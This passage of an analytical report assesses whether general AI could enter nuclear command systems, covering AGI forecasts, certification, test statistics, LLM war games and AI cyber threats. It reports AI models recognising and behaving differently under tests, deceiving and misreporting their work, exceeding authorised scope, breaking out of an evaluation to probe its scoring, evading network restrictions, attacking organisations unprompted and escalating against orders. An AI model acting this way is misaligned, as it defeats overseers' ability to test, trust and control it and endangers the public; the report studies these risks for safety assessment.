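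None of these definitions fits a nuclear headquarters very well. A defence ministry could afford a system that cost 50 times as much as its staff, and a secret military system would not be commercially available. A system could also do every job in STRATCOM's operations centre without outperforming tax lawyers. This suggests that a system general enough to matter for NC3 could come before the institute's date. But the institute's definition does not cover a system's worst-case behaviour, which matters far more in a warning centre than in most offices.

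80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* notes that forecasting takes different skills from research, which is another reason for caution about any survey of AI researchers. A specialist in one kind of algorithm may have thought little about trends across the field. The superforecasters offer some reassurance on this point, since they were chosen for their forecasting skill and gave slightly earlier dates than the experts.

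### The chance that a new component will outlast the wait for AGI

The institute's dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, so an assessor has to multiply them by the chance that it does:

P(AGI by 2050) = P(AGI before 2100) × P(by 2050 | before 2100) = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

The same multiplication gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. A component fielded in 2035 with a 30-year life would therefore have about a 40% chance of being in service at the same time as AGI by the middle of its life, and about 60% by the end. The table extends this to other periods, assuming that the probability starts at zero in 2026 and rises steadily between the panel's dates.

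| Period considered | Ends in | Chance that AGI exists by then |
|---|---|---|
| A five-year assessment begun in 2026 | 2031 | 8% |
| The horizon that McDonnell and colleagues used | 2035 | 14% |
| A component fielded in 2035 and kept for 15 years | 2050 | 40% |
| The same component kept for 30 years | 2065 | 60% |
| The same component kept for 50 years | 2085 | Between 60% and 80% |

On this slow forecast, most of the probability of general AI arriving falls after a five-year window like the one used at the Institute for Security and Technology's workshop. A window that short is reasonable for deciding which software to install next year, but much less so for deciding what a command aircraft should be able to do without AI, because the aircraft will probably still be flying in the 2060s.

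A long service life also makes the answer less sensitive to changes in the forecasts. If every date slipped by ten years, the chance of AGI by 2065 would fall from 60% to about 47%, whereas the chance within the five-year window would disappear. Someone buying equipment to last 30 years can therefore pay less attention to each revision than someone planning for 2031. If Metaculus is right, AGI will exist before the component enters service, and engineers will face the question while still building it.

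These percentages are only approximate, because multiplying two medians does not give the median of the products. Suppose three experts gave these answers, which are invented:

| Expert | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 25% | 20% |
| B | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| C | 95% | 90% | 86% |

Multiplying the medians of the two middle columns, 80% and 50%, gives 40%, but the median expert's actual chance of AGI by 2050 is 25%. With other answers, the product could be too low instead of too high, and it is impossible to tell which without the individual responses.

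The wording of the question adds some uncertainty too, because panellists predicted when most of the panel would *agree* that AGI exists, which might be years after the technology arrives. Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which announced the panel, show that the institute had to correct its report of an earlier, similarly framed question. The result is precise enough to distinguish 8% from 60%, but not 55% from 65%.

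The survey did not cover superintelligence. The researchers whose views 80,000 Hours reviews saw about a 50% chance of an "intelligence explosion", a very rapid run of further progress, once AI could do all tasks. Combined with the 60% above, that would suggest roughly a 30% chance that AGI arrives in the component's lifetime and an explosion follows at some point. This estimate mixes two surveys with different definitions, and the explosion might come after 2065, so it only weakly supports Hays's statement about superintelligence.

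### What would keep it out

The chance that AGI ends up inside NC3 is smaller than the chance that it exists:

P(AGI in NC3) = P(AGI exists in time) × P(a government admits it | it exists)

If AGI has a 60% chance of existing during the systems' service life, the chance that it enters nuclear command depends on how likely governments would be to allow it in. The overall chance would be 3% if that likelihood were 5%, and 30% if it were 50%. No survey has estimated that likelihood, and the available evidence is mixed.

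Certification is the strongest barrier to general AI entering nuclear command systems. The satellites that provide missile warning and carry nuclear orders have gone through a formal process meant to ensure they perform exactly as intended, even under attack. Hays argues that existing oversight cannot assess software whose outputs vary and which may change over time. He proposes a national authority that would certify AI for NC3 and have to retest a system whenever the model or its surroundings changed materially. No such authority exists, so there is no proper way to bring AGI into NC3.

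In a chapter of *On the Horizon* (Ahmed, Badu and colleagues, 2025), Andrew Fishberg, a robotics researcher at MIT, asks whether AI is "worth the squeeze" for NC3. His answer depends on whether engineers can verify it. Commanders need assurances about the worst case, so good average performance isn't enough. A program that routes messages might make one mistake in a million on ordinary days and still fail every time an enemy jams a satellite. Its average performance would still look good because jamming is rare in peacetime.

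Fishberg reports that it is becoming possible to prove that AI is reliable for certain classes of problem. For example, engineers can sometimes prove that no small change to an image will alter a classifier's answer. To prove something similar about a general system, they would first have to state exactly what counts as a wrong answer in every task it might perform. Fishberg wants governments to extend the nuclear taboo, the strong norm against using nuclear weapons, to AI that nobody can verify. This would keep AGI out of NC3 until it could be verified.

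Even so, he calls partial integration of AI into the nuclear chain "seemingly inevitable", because some part of the chain will probably use a technology with so many applications. This reasoning is persuasive for AI in general and for jobs such as scheduling repairs, but it does not follow that a government would let AGI advise a president.

Military caution points the same way for now. Hays notes that the United States has made no explicit policy decision to integrate AI into the critical decision points of NC3. Scharre and Depp judge that nuclear uses of AI are currently a lower priority. Both have followed the subject for years and neither claims that work has stopped, so their view is a useful check on more excited accounts. Correll's list of current tasks is slightly at odds with it, but he was speaking about nuclear and advanced conventional forces together, so most of the AI he had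 in mind may have nothing to do with NC3. Scharre and Depp are also describing priorities in 2026, which makes their judgement good evidence about the next budget but poor evidence about 2050.

Old hardware and classified networks are weaker barriers, because the Pentagon is already paying to remove them. The Cipher Brief describes how digital systems are replacing 1980s technology, and the designers of Evolved Strategic Satcom made it modular partly so that AI could be added later. Cotton told the Senate in 2025 that STRATCOM needed advanced computing platforms at several levels of classification. He also saw a chance to "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML [machine learning] into the nuclear systems architecture."

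### How it might get in anyway

A general AI system might enter NC3 without anyone deciding to buy one. The Pentagon distinguishes between modernising a system and sustaining it, but sustainment can include inserting new components that "add capability", according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Approaches for Managing the Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2017 to 2046*. A communications network fielded in 2035 with ordinary software could therefore receive an AI upgrade in 2045 as part of its upkeep. The rules for upgrades would determine whether anyone reviewed it as a new risk.

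General AI could also enter NC3 through shared equipment. Hays notes that today's protected satellites are certified for nuclear use but mostly carry conventional traffic. If a later network also carried both kinds of traffic, and the armed forces installed a general model to manage the conventional messages, the model would be inside NC3 as soon as a launch order passed through. Warning data pose a similar problem because the military is launching larger numbers of cheaper satellites that may contribute to NC3 without being certified for it. Hays warns that deployment is moving faster than work on how to certify them.

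Military staffs also use general-purpose models in work close to nuclear command. Scharre and Depp told War on the Rocks that the Pentagon had used AI in recent operations, most notably for intelligence analysis and planning in Iran. The daily military use of Claude, mentioned earlier, is part of the same trend. A planning staff that has relied on a model through a conventional war will find it hard to stop using it when the war threatens to become nuclear, particularly if the alternative is slower. Hays cautions against treating speed as the measure of success, but officers would find that advice harder to follow if they believed a rival was moving faster.

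There is little evidence about rivals. Scharre and Depp call China's 2024 understanding with the United States a valuable first step, but it still allows AI that only gives advice. The study of Chinese procurement that AI Frontiers cites found no nuclear requests, though it would have missed secret purchases. Russia's Perimeter is a Soviet design, so it is weak evidence of what Moscow would do with a language model. Hays tells American planners to anticipate increasingly sophisticated AI in both countries' command systems, which is sensible for planning but does not establish that either country has installed any.

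Fishberg worries that governments will integrate AI too early because they are afraid of falling behind, and secrecy makes that fear hard to dispel. For example, Chinese officials who read Correll's Omaha remarks could conclude that the United States was putting AI into its launch system, although he did not say so.

Assessors could wait to examine AGI software until somebody proposes to install it, since an aircraft may fly for 30 years but its programs will change many times. Waiting works less well for features that engineers fix early and can alter only at great expense, such as whether a radar has a separate line to the command centre or whether a crew can operate the equipment by hand. Those features determine how much harm a later AI system could do, and contractors are designing some of them now.

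### What would settle the matter

Published requirements for new equipment would be the most informative evidence about American plans. At Correll's nomination hearing, a member of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2025) praised Cotton's roadmap for developing NC3 technology. If STRATCOM disclosed which functions in that roadmap may use general-purpose models and which must use deterministic software, outsiders would no longer have to infer its intentions from speeches. Requiring deterministic software for warning and message validation would be good evidence that AGI will stay out of those functions for at least one generation of equipment, while requiring hardware to leave room for large models would suggest the opposite.

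A confirmed case of a general-purpose model performing an NC3 function would be stronger evidence than any forecast. The model would fall well short of AGI, but its installation would mean that some authority had found a way to approve such software, and more capable versions could then be installed as upgrades. A model that ranks warnings would be stronger evidence than one that orders spare parts.

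A binding ban could keep general AI out of nuclear command systems, but states have not agreed on one, and Hays finds that they lack even shared norms on AI in nuclear decisions. Inspectors would have trouble verifying a ban between states because, as Fishberg observes, algorithms have no isotopic signature, the physical trace used to identify nuclear material, and anyone can copy or alter software instantly. A domestic law would be easier to enforce, because auditors could inspect the government's own machines. But it would have to stay in force through 15 congressional elections to cover a component with a 30-year service life.

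## Do general systems fail in ways that tests for narrow systems miss?

Any authority considering a general-purpose model for nuclear command would want to see test results first, as it would for older software. The standard engineering method for inferring reliability from such results suits a launch classifier reasonably well, but it rests on two assumptions that are harder to defend for a general system.

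### What 3,000 clean trials prove

Suppose a program fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the other trials. The probability that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. Engineers who have seen n clean trials can rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out comes from this equation:

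(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 3,000 trials without a failure, engineers can therefore claim that the program fails less than 0.1% of the time. The satellite program discussed earlier needed 300,000 harmless readings for the same reason. If one trial fails, engineers need about 4,700 trials in total to support the same claim.

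The rule applies only if test conditions resemble the conditions of use. If 1% of the 3,000 trials imitate a nuclear crisis and the rest imitate peacetime, only 30 trials bear on crises. Those 30 show that the program fails less than about 10% of the time in a crisis, a much weaker claim. If none of the trials imitates a crisis, the clean record is no evidence of how the program would perform in one.

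The other assumption is that the system behaves the same way when somebody is testing it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system recognises nine tests out of ten and never fails when it does. Its failure rate in testing is then a tenth of its failure rate in use:

Highest failure rate in use ≈ (3/n) ÷ (1 − share of tests recognised)

If a system recognises 90% of its tests as tests, 3,000 trials without a failure allow engineers to claim only that it fails less than 1% of the time. If it recognised every test, no number of trials would help. Testers usually don't know what share of tests the system recognises, so they can't correct for it.

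Engineers can test a classifier that detects missile launches on most of what a satellite is likely to record by varying the season, the angle of the sun and the type of missile. Tests can't cover the inputs of a language model advising a headquarters as fully, because it can receive any text, including a report of a situation nobody has imagined. Rewording a few scenarios doesn't solve this problem, because the trials are no longer independent. Testing 300 versions of each of ten crises may reveal little more than testing each crisis once. *Machine Learning and Nuclear Command* (Rautenbach, 2022) cites research by Anthropic which found that the overall ability of large models grows predictably with the resources used to train them, but that their specific abilities and outputs remain hard to predict.

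Someone also has to grade the answers. If a specialist needs half an hour to decide whether a draft strike option is sound, grading 3,000 takes 1,500 hours, or most of a working year.

The second assumption is also safer for the classifier, because a recorded rocket plume is the same set of numbers in a laboratory as at a ground station. But a written scenario can contain clues that it is a test, such as invented country names or a question with an obviously correct answer. These clues may help explain why frontier models sometimes behave differently in tests, as Rendall and colleagues noted.

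### Three language models in a nuclear crisis

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) gives detailed evidence of how much a general model's behaviour can depend on test conditions. Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. The states loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had 1,944 warheads, and the other had 347 but a far larger army.

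Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, announced an action and then chose one, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The models chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war, and saw a description of each but not the numbers Payne used for scoring. When a model chose a nuclear option, the software had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with a more extreme one. Only the model whose choice was replaced learned that this was an accident.

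Nine games had no deadline apart from a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and if neither side had won by then, the side with more territory won.

| Result | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won without a deadline | 100% | 25% | 0% |
| Games won with a deadline | 33% | 38% | 75% |
| Crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
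| Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached strategic nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The win rates leave out the games that models played against themselves.

GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most between the two conditions, crossing the threshold for tactical nuclear use 17% of the time without a deadline and every time with one. Both of its strategic nuclear wars began when the accident rule escalated a choice that was already extreme, while Gemini deliberately chose strategic nuclear war once. None of the three models ever chose any of the eight concessions, even when losing.

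A tester who had used only the open-ended games would have called GPT-5.2 cautious. Running thousands more of those games would have made the tester more confident in that judgment, but the tester still wouldn't have learned how the model behaves under a deadline.

Similarly, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but only 40% of the time at the highest levels. In the remaining cases at the highest levels, it went further than announced. This shows that a model's record at low stakes can be a poor guide to what it does at high stakes. It isn't evidence that Claude would deceive its own operators, because bluffing an opponent was within the rules.

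The models also reacted differently to the same alarming intelligence. In one scenario, both sides received reports that the other was preparing a massive first strike. Gemini started a strategic nuclear war on the fourth turn of a game against GPT-5.2. In a game against Gemini, Claude first returned its forces to their starting positions, because the reports came with only moderate confidence and acting on them could cause the war it was trying to prevent.

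The deadline may not explain the whole change in GPT-5.2. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, and he acknowledges that he cannot fully separate their effect from that of the rest of each scenario. Players in the first-strike scenario read that failing to act first "means certain destruction", and players in another read that defeat would end their nation's independence. None of the open-ended scenarios included a threat as severe. Time pressure and stakes therefore rose together, as they might in a real crisis, but an engineer trying to fix the fault would need to know which of them mattered.

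### Signalling or use: the disputed 95%

News reports disagree about how often the models in Payne's study threatened or used nuclear weapons. King's College London reported in *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) that the models threatened nuclear strikes in 95% of scenarios, while Computer Weekly reported that they launched strikes in 95%. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* put tactical nuclear use at about 75% of games, but Payne wrote in a blog post, quoted in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), that it happened in almost all of them.

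Payne's paper gives 95% for both signalling and use, and both figures fit his other results. Both sides signalled that they might use nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games, and at least one side crossed the threshold for tactical use in 20. In the one game without tactical use, GPT-5.2 played against itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond signalling.

The lower figure comes from counting players instead of games. With two players in each of 21 games, there were 42 chances for a player to cross the threshold, and the three models' results imply that players did so 32 times, or 76%. Computer Weekly also reported a 79% rate of tactical use for GPT-5.2, but that is Gemini's result.

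The 95% figure refers to nuclear use as Payne defines it, but his definition is slightly too broad. He counts every option from "limited nuclear use" upwards, and two of those options are threats to destroy cities rather than attacks. He mentions three occasions on which a state made a strategic threat without the full effects of nuclear war. If each came from a different game in which nobody fired a nuclear weapon, nuclear use occurred in 17 of the 21 games, or 81%.

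### What the games leave out

Even the corrected figure isn't an estimate of how often an AI adviser would recommend a nuclear strike. The models played leaders, not advisers, and nothing was at stake. A model told to win a game may treat using nuclear weapons as just another move. Payne writes that no one proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions.

The rules also favoured escalation, because territory decided the winner and the side that chose the more extreme action generally gained territory. A leader in a real crisis would have to think about the millions of people who might die, but the game didn't penalise players for deaths. Since no humans played under the same rules, it's impossible to tell how much of the escalation came from the models and how much from the game.

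Older studies used different rules and also found escalation. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had five models, including GPT-4, run countries in simulated conflicts. According to the summary in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, all five escalated at first, sometimes suddenly and unpredictably. Peaceful actions were still more common, and violent or nuclear ones were rare.

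A short test is most likely to miss rare failures. If a model recommended a nuclear strike in one of every 1,000 simulated crises, a tester who ran 100 of them would have about a 90% chance of seeing no such recommendation.

The same summary covers a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues of 12 newer models. In their simulations, better reasoning did not make catastrophic behaviour less likely, and models sometimes launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. A model that ignores orders is a different hazard from one that only gives aggressive advice, because the usual safeguard against aggressive advice is to tell the model to stop. But these crises were also fictional, so the results are weak evidence of how the models would behave in real use.

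### Models that exceed their instructions

Developers have found related faults in models that do ordinary tasks. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on reporting its work.

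The fault seems to be linked to an improvement. The new model was less prone to giving up on difficult tasks, a habit OpenAI calls "model laziness". But according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, it sometimes carried on without permission and used outside tools when that could be unsafe. Jain said it is difficult to balance persistence with staying within limits. In a warning centre, a persistent agent might find a missing radar record, or it might search a network it has no permission to enter.

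The earlier GPT-6 Astra has a similar weakness. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, found the model more likely than two previous OpenAI models to attack software suppliers without authorisation in a simulation. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives the rate as 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, so the public version's rate may be lower.

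There is also evidence that models interfere with the test itself. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI, investigated the OpenAI agents that broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, and judged in its August report that their main aim seemed to be to learn how the evaluation's scoring program worked. A launch classifier can give wrong answers in a test, but it has no means of trying to find out how the test is scored.

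These cases support testing as much as they undermine it, because tests revealed most of the faults. Ten runs would have about a 97% chance of exposing a fault that appears 29.2% of the time, but only about a 50% chance if it appears 6.3% of the time. A fault that appears once in 10,000 runs would probably escape anything short of a very large test programme. The published cases are therefore mostly faults that were easy to find, and that the model didn't hide from its testers or didn't hide well enough.

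Hays wants a national authority to retest AI for NC3 after every material change. The shelved model illustrates why, since a new version can be better at finishing tasks and worse at staying within limits. The retests would have to include tests that the previous version passed easily.

Monitoring a model in use would help, but it might be too slow. Mint describes an incident on 20 September 2026 in which an agent that OpenAI was training offline got round a network restriction and reached a public chatbot. A monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. Those delays may be acceptable in a laboratory, but a president might have under ten minutes to decide whether to launch.

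### Whether a person would catch the mistake

The usual answer to all this is that a person would check the advice. How much protection this gives depends on the second term of a simple product:

P(leader acts on bad advice) = P(advice is bad) × P(leader accepts it | it is bad)

Testing the model alone measures only the first term. The second depends partly on how convincing the model is when it is wrong. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), by researchers from the AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, compared the persuasiveness of AI and humans. The humans included 56 elite debaters with an average of almost nine years' competition experience, four of whom were world champions. The debaters chose the policy positions they expected to argue best and spent an average of eight paid hours preparing.

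They shifted people's attitudes by 8.3 percentage points compared with a control group. AI shifted them by a further 4.6 points (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 6.1), so its total effect was about 13 points, over 50% larger.

The result weakens the idea that an experienced person will usually win an argument with a machine. The skewed adviser described earlier could be wrong about a warning and still make the more persuasive case for it. But the result doesn't measure how often an officer would accept a false warning, because the participants discussed policy in writing, whereas an officer would have training, colleagues and other sources of information. It also doesn't show that a model asked to summarise reports would try to persuade anyone.

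A second officer may add little protection if both officers read the same AI summary, because an error in the summary could mislead them both, just as one faulty program can corrupt the data from two sensors. Having one officer work from the raw reports would be safer, although it takes longer.

Rautenbach describes workshops held by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, where experts found it hard to believe that a state would launch a pre-emptive nuclear attack based only on an algorithm's forecast. They thought leaders would wait for confirmation from early-warning sensors. Rautenbach doubts this, because people may come to trust machines more, and because a leader who waits for the sensors gives up the head start that the forecast was supposed to provide.

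Players in Wehsener and colleagues' exercise trusted human sources more than machines, which supports the more hopeful view. But the exercise was in 2023, with fictional tools that no player had used for long. An officer who has worked with a good AI adviser every day for two years may react differently.

### Narrow systems break too

There is a strong case that narrow systems fail in these ways too. The Soviet satellite system that mistook sunlight for missiles in 1983 had one task, and it failed under conditions its designers had not covered. Machine-learning classifiers can also be fooled by "adversarial examples", which Avin and Amadae (2019) describe in *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons* as inputs that an attacker designs so that a trained model reliably gives the wrong answer. When they wrote, years of research had not produced a robust defence.

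The 3/n rule does not account for adversarial examples, even for a narrow classifier. It applies to inputs drawn at random from the test conditions, but an enemy would choose inputs deliberately. A classifier that failed on fewer than one in 1,000 ordinary readings could fail every time on a reading an attacker had prepared.

Systems with narrow tasks can't always be tested properly either. Rautenbach says that in the early 1980s, the Soviet Union had about 300 operatives watch for 292 signs of a coming Western attack, including the location of nuclear warheads. A primitive computer then used their reports to calculate whether to strike first. The program's task was narrow, but nobody could have tested it properly because there had never been a nuclear first strike from which to learn what the signs looked like.

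Narrow software can also behave differently under test. In 2015, American regulators announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. Engineers had written that software deliberately, so investigators could look for it in the code. Equivalent behaviour in a language model emerges in training without anyone writing it, and inspectors don't yet have a dependable way to find it by examining the model.

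General and narrow systems seem to differ only in degree on the assumption about test conditions. General models are used in a wider range of situations, so tests cover a smaller share of them. The two kinds of system differ more sharply on the assumption about behaving the same way under test, because an ordinary classifier lacks the information to recognise a test and has no way to act on it.

Restricting what a general model can receive and do would narrow both gaps. Avin and Amadae list limits on functions, authority and inputs as standard ways to protect a computer system. The frozen three-answer model described earlier, for example, would be almost as easy to test as a classifier. Test messages copied from real ones would contain no clues that they were tests.

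But Avin and Amadae also point out that such restrictions limit autonomy, which needs many functions and inputs. An adviser that reads intelligence reports and drafts options needs free text, which contains the clues.

Testers could hide the clues by mixing test events with real traffic. Doing this on a live nuclear network would be reckless, since a training tape caused the false warning at NORAD in 1979. They would instead need a separate copy of the warning centre that receives the same routine traffic, plus invented crises. The copy would be expensive to build, but it would also be useful for testing narrow systems and training crews.

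### An exercise that could decide it

Payne's games had AI leaders and no humans. He also cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues that compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. In that study, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and highly sensitive to how the scenario was framed. Neither study paired a human decision-maker with an AI adviser, the arrangement governments are considering.

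A better experiment would compare two advisers, a narrow tool and a general model. Engineers would first test both in the usual way until the results supported the same claim about each, for example that it gives seriously wrong advice in fewer than 1% of cases. Teams of serving or retired officers would then use them in simulated crises that differed only in whether there was a deadline. This would also separate the effect of time pressure from that of stakes, which Payne's games could not do.

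If both advisers kept to the 1% failure rate, ordinary tests would be good enough for general systems, at least under the conditions in the exercise. If both exceeded it by a similar amount, the tests would be at fault, and assessors would have little reason to treat general AI separately. If the general adviser exceeded it by far more than the narrow tool did, that would be direct evidence that the usual tests miss its failures. Checking a claimed 1% failure rate takes at least 300 pieces of advice from each adviser, all without a failure. That is possible if every crisis calls for a dozen or more, though pieces of advice given within one crisis aren't fully independent.

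The organisers could also measure whether people catch mistakes by giving some teams an adviser with a known fault. They would need about 40 teams in each group to distinguish an 80% chance of noticing the fault from a 50% chance. That is far more teams than a typical table-top exercise has, but the teams could be small and the crises short.

Officers in an exercise would know that the crisis was not real, and a capable model might recognise this too. The organisers could estimate how this affects the model's advice by running the same scenarios with and without obvious signs of an exercise. If the advice changed, they would know how far to discount the model's clean record.

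## Can advanced AI endanger nuclear command from outside?

Careful testing protects nuclear command only from software that its own government installs. Someone else's AI could still break into the networks that carry warnings and orders, help an enemy find the weapons meant for retaliation, or give a leader false information. An assessment limited to AI integrated into nuclear command would leave out almost all of these threats.

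Government testers have measured how well AI breaks into networks, but nobody has published a comparable measurement of how well it hunts submarines. The debate about submarines therefore rests on physics, cost estimates and simple probability.

### How well AI breaks into networks

The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British testing body, builds simulated networks called cyber ranges and tells AI models to attack them. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over "The Last Ones", a range that imitates a company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts, but it already had access to the network, which had no active defenders.

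AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May, a newer version of the model had succeeded in six of ten attempts. That version also completed "Cooling Tower", a range built around industrial control systems, in three of ten. AISI tracks the length of the cyber tasks that leading models can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February, it had lowered its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, and two newer models then exceeded that trend.

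In December, two OpenAI models solved a harder cyber range called Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took about 15 hours and cost about $168.

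Twelve successes in 12 runs support a fairly strong claim about this one network. A model with a true success rate below about 78% would succeed in all 12 runs less than 5% of the time, by the same reasoning as the 3/n rule.

AISI's test results support a much weaker claim about NC3. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no security staff were there to respond to the attack. A configuration error also gave the models more access at the start than the testers intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

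AISI also notes that all of Zero Energy's computers were on site, which is unusual for a company today. This may make the range slightly more relevant to nuclear command, since classified military networks are more likely to be self-contained. But a warning centre is staffed day and night.

OpenAI had already rated GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Under the 2025 edition of its Preparedness Framework, a model reaches this level if it can, for example, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal. A company's rating of its own product deserves some suspicion. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating what Mythos could do. The AISI results are better evidence because AISI does not sell AI models.

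OpenAI says the public version of Astra refuses advanced cyber requests, but those refusals would not stop a state that trained its own model or stole one. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites a five-level scale of computer security on which only the top level can withstand a determined attack by a well-resourced state. AI companies generally reach level two or three.

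### What AI agents have reached so far

AI agents have also broken into real organisations without anyone asking them to. The OpenAI agents that broke out of a test in July 2026 attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR counted about 1,200 agents in that test, about 700 of which joined the attack. In the same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had probed US government sites over the summer (*OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*).

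None of these reports says that an agent reached a nuclear system. Probing a government site also falls far short of entering a missile-warning network.

The Hugging Face case is still worrying for nuclear command because identifying the attacker took so long. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not find until 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). Cortino and Murphy raise the danger of blaming the wrong country for an intrusion. That danger would be greater if similar agents strayed into a warning network during a crisis, because even their owner might not know they had done so.

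Deliberate attacks with AI have been cruder so far. According to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, the NCSC has recorded several intrusions since September 2026 in which attackers used autonomous tools. The tools exploited simple weaknesses, such as easily guessed passwords, rather than newly discovered flaws, but did so faster than people could.

### What isolation and old equipment protect

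Attackers lose their easiest way into a network if it has no internet connection. The AISI ranges are weak evidence about this barrier because the models started with access to the test network.

Isolation is never complete, though, because warning data have to come in, orders have to go out, and engineers have to install updates and replace parts. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010 and built without modern AI, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant even though the plant's control network was not connected to the internet. An assessor who adopts Shanahan's wider boundary, which includes every system that intersects with nuclear command, would therefore also have to examine contractors and suppliers.

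Old equipment protects in a different way, because few attackers know how it works and ready-made attack tools don't fit it. This advantage may be shrinking, since the Astra models analysed unfamiliar services in Zero Energy and built their own tools, according to Help Net Security.

Old systems are also hard to repair. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* describes older operational systems that are difficult to patch or can't run modern security controls. Haigh advises organisations to take a legacy system offline if they can't scan, patch or monitor it effectively. A government can't take a missile-warning radar offline until it has a replacement, which will probably contain more ordinary software.

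An intruder might not be able to launch anything but could still do harm. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, considers it unlikely that anyone could hack a launch-on-warning system outright. But he thinks attackers could use flaws found by AI to confuse or delay the system, or to make its owners trust it less. A state that doubted its own warnings might miss a real attack, or might launch early for fear of being blinded.

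### Finding the weapons meant for retaliation

A rival that could destroy a state's nuclear weapons would not need to enter that state's command network. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect AI-based intelligence to make warheads, missiles and submarines much easier to locate. They also warn that autonomous weapons could attack command sites and nuclear forces especially quickly.

They define AGI as AI that can pursue complex goals on its own over long periods and is at least as good as the most competent humans in every area of thought. Such a system could do the intelligence work itself or speed up the research behind narrower military tools.

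According to Pimpale, a disarming attacker must prevent launch on warning, destroy the submarines, mobile launchers and silos, stop any missiles that survive, and overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons. He argues that these tasks are possible in principle but have always cost too much. For example, missile defence is uneconomic if a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million. If AI cut the interceptor's cost to $100,000 while the rival's missiles stayed at $1 million, defence would become cheaper than attack. Pimpale thinks AI could reduce the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s.

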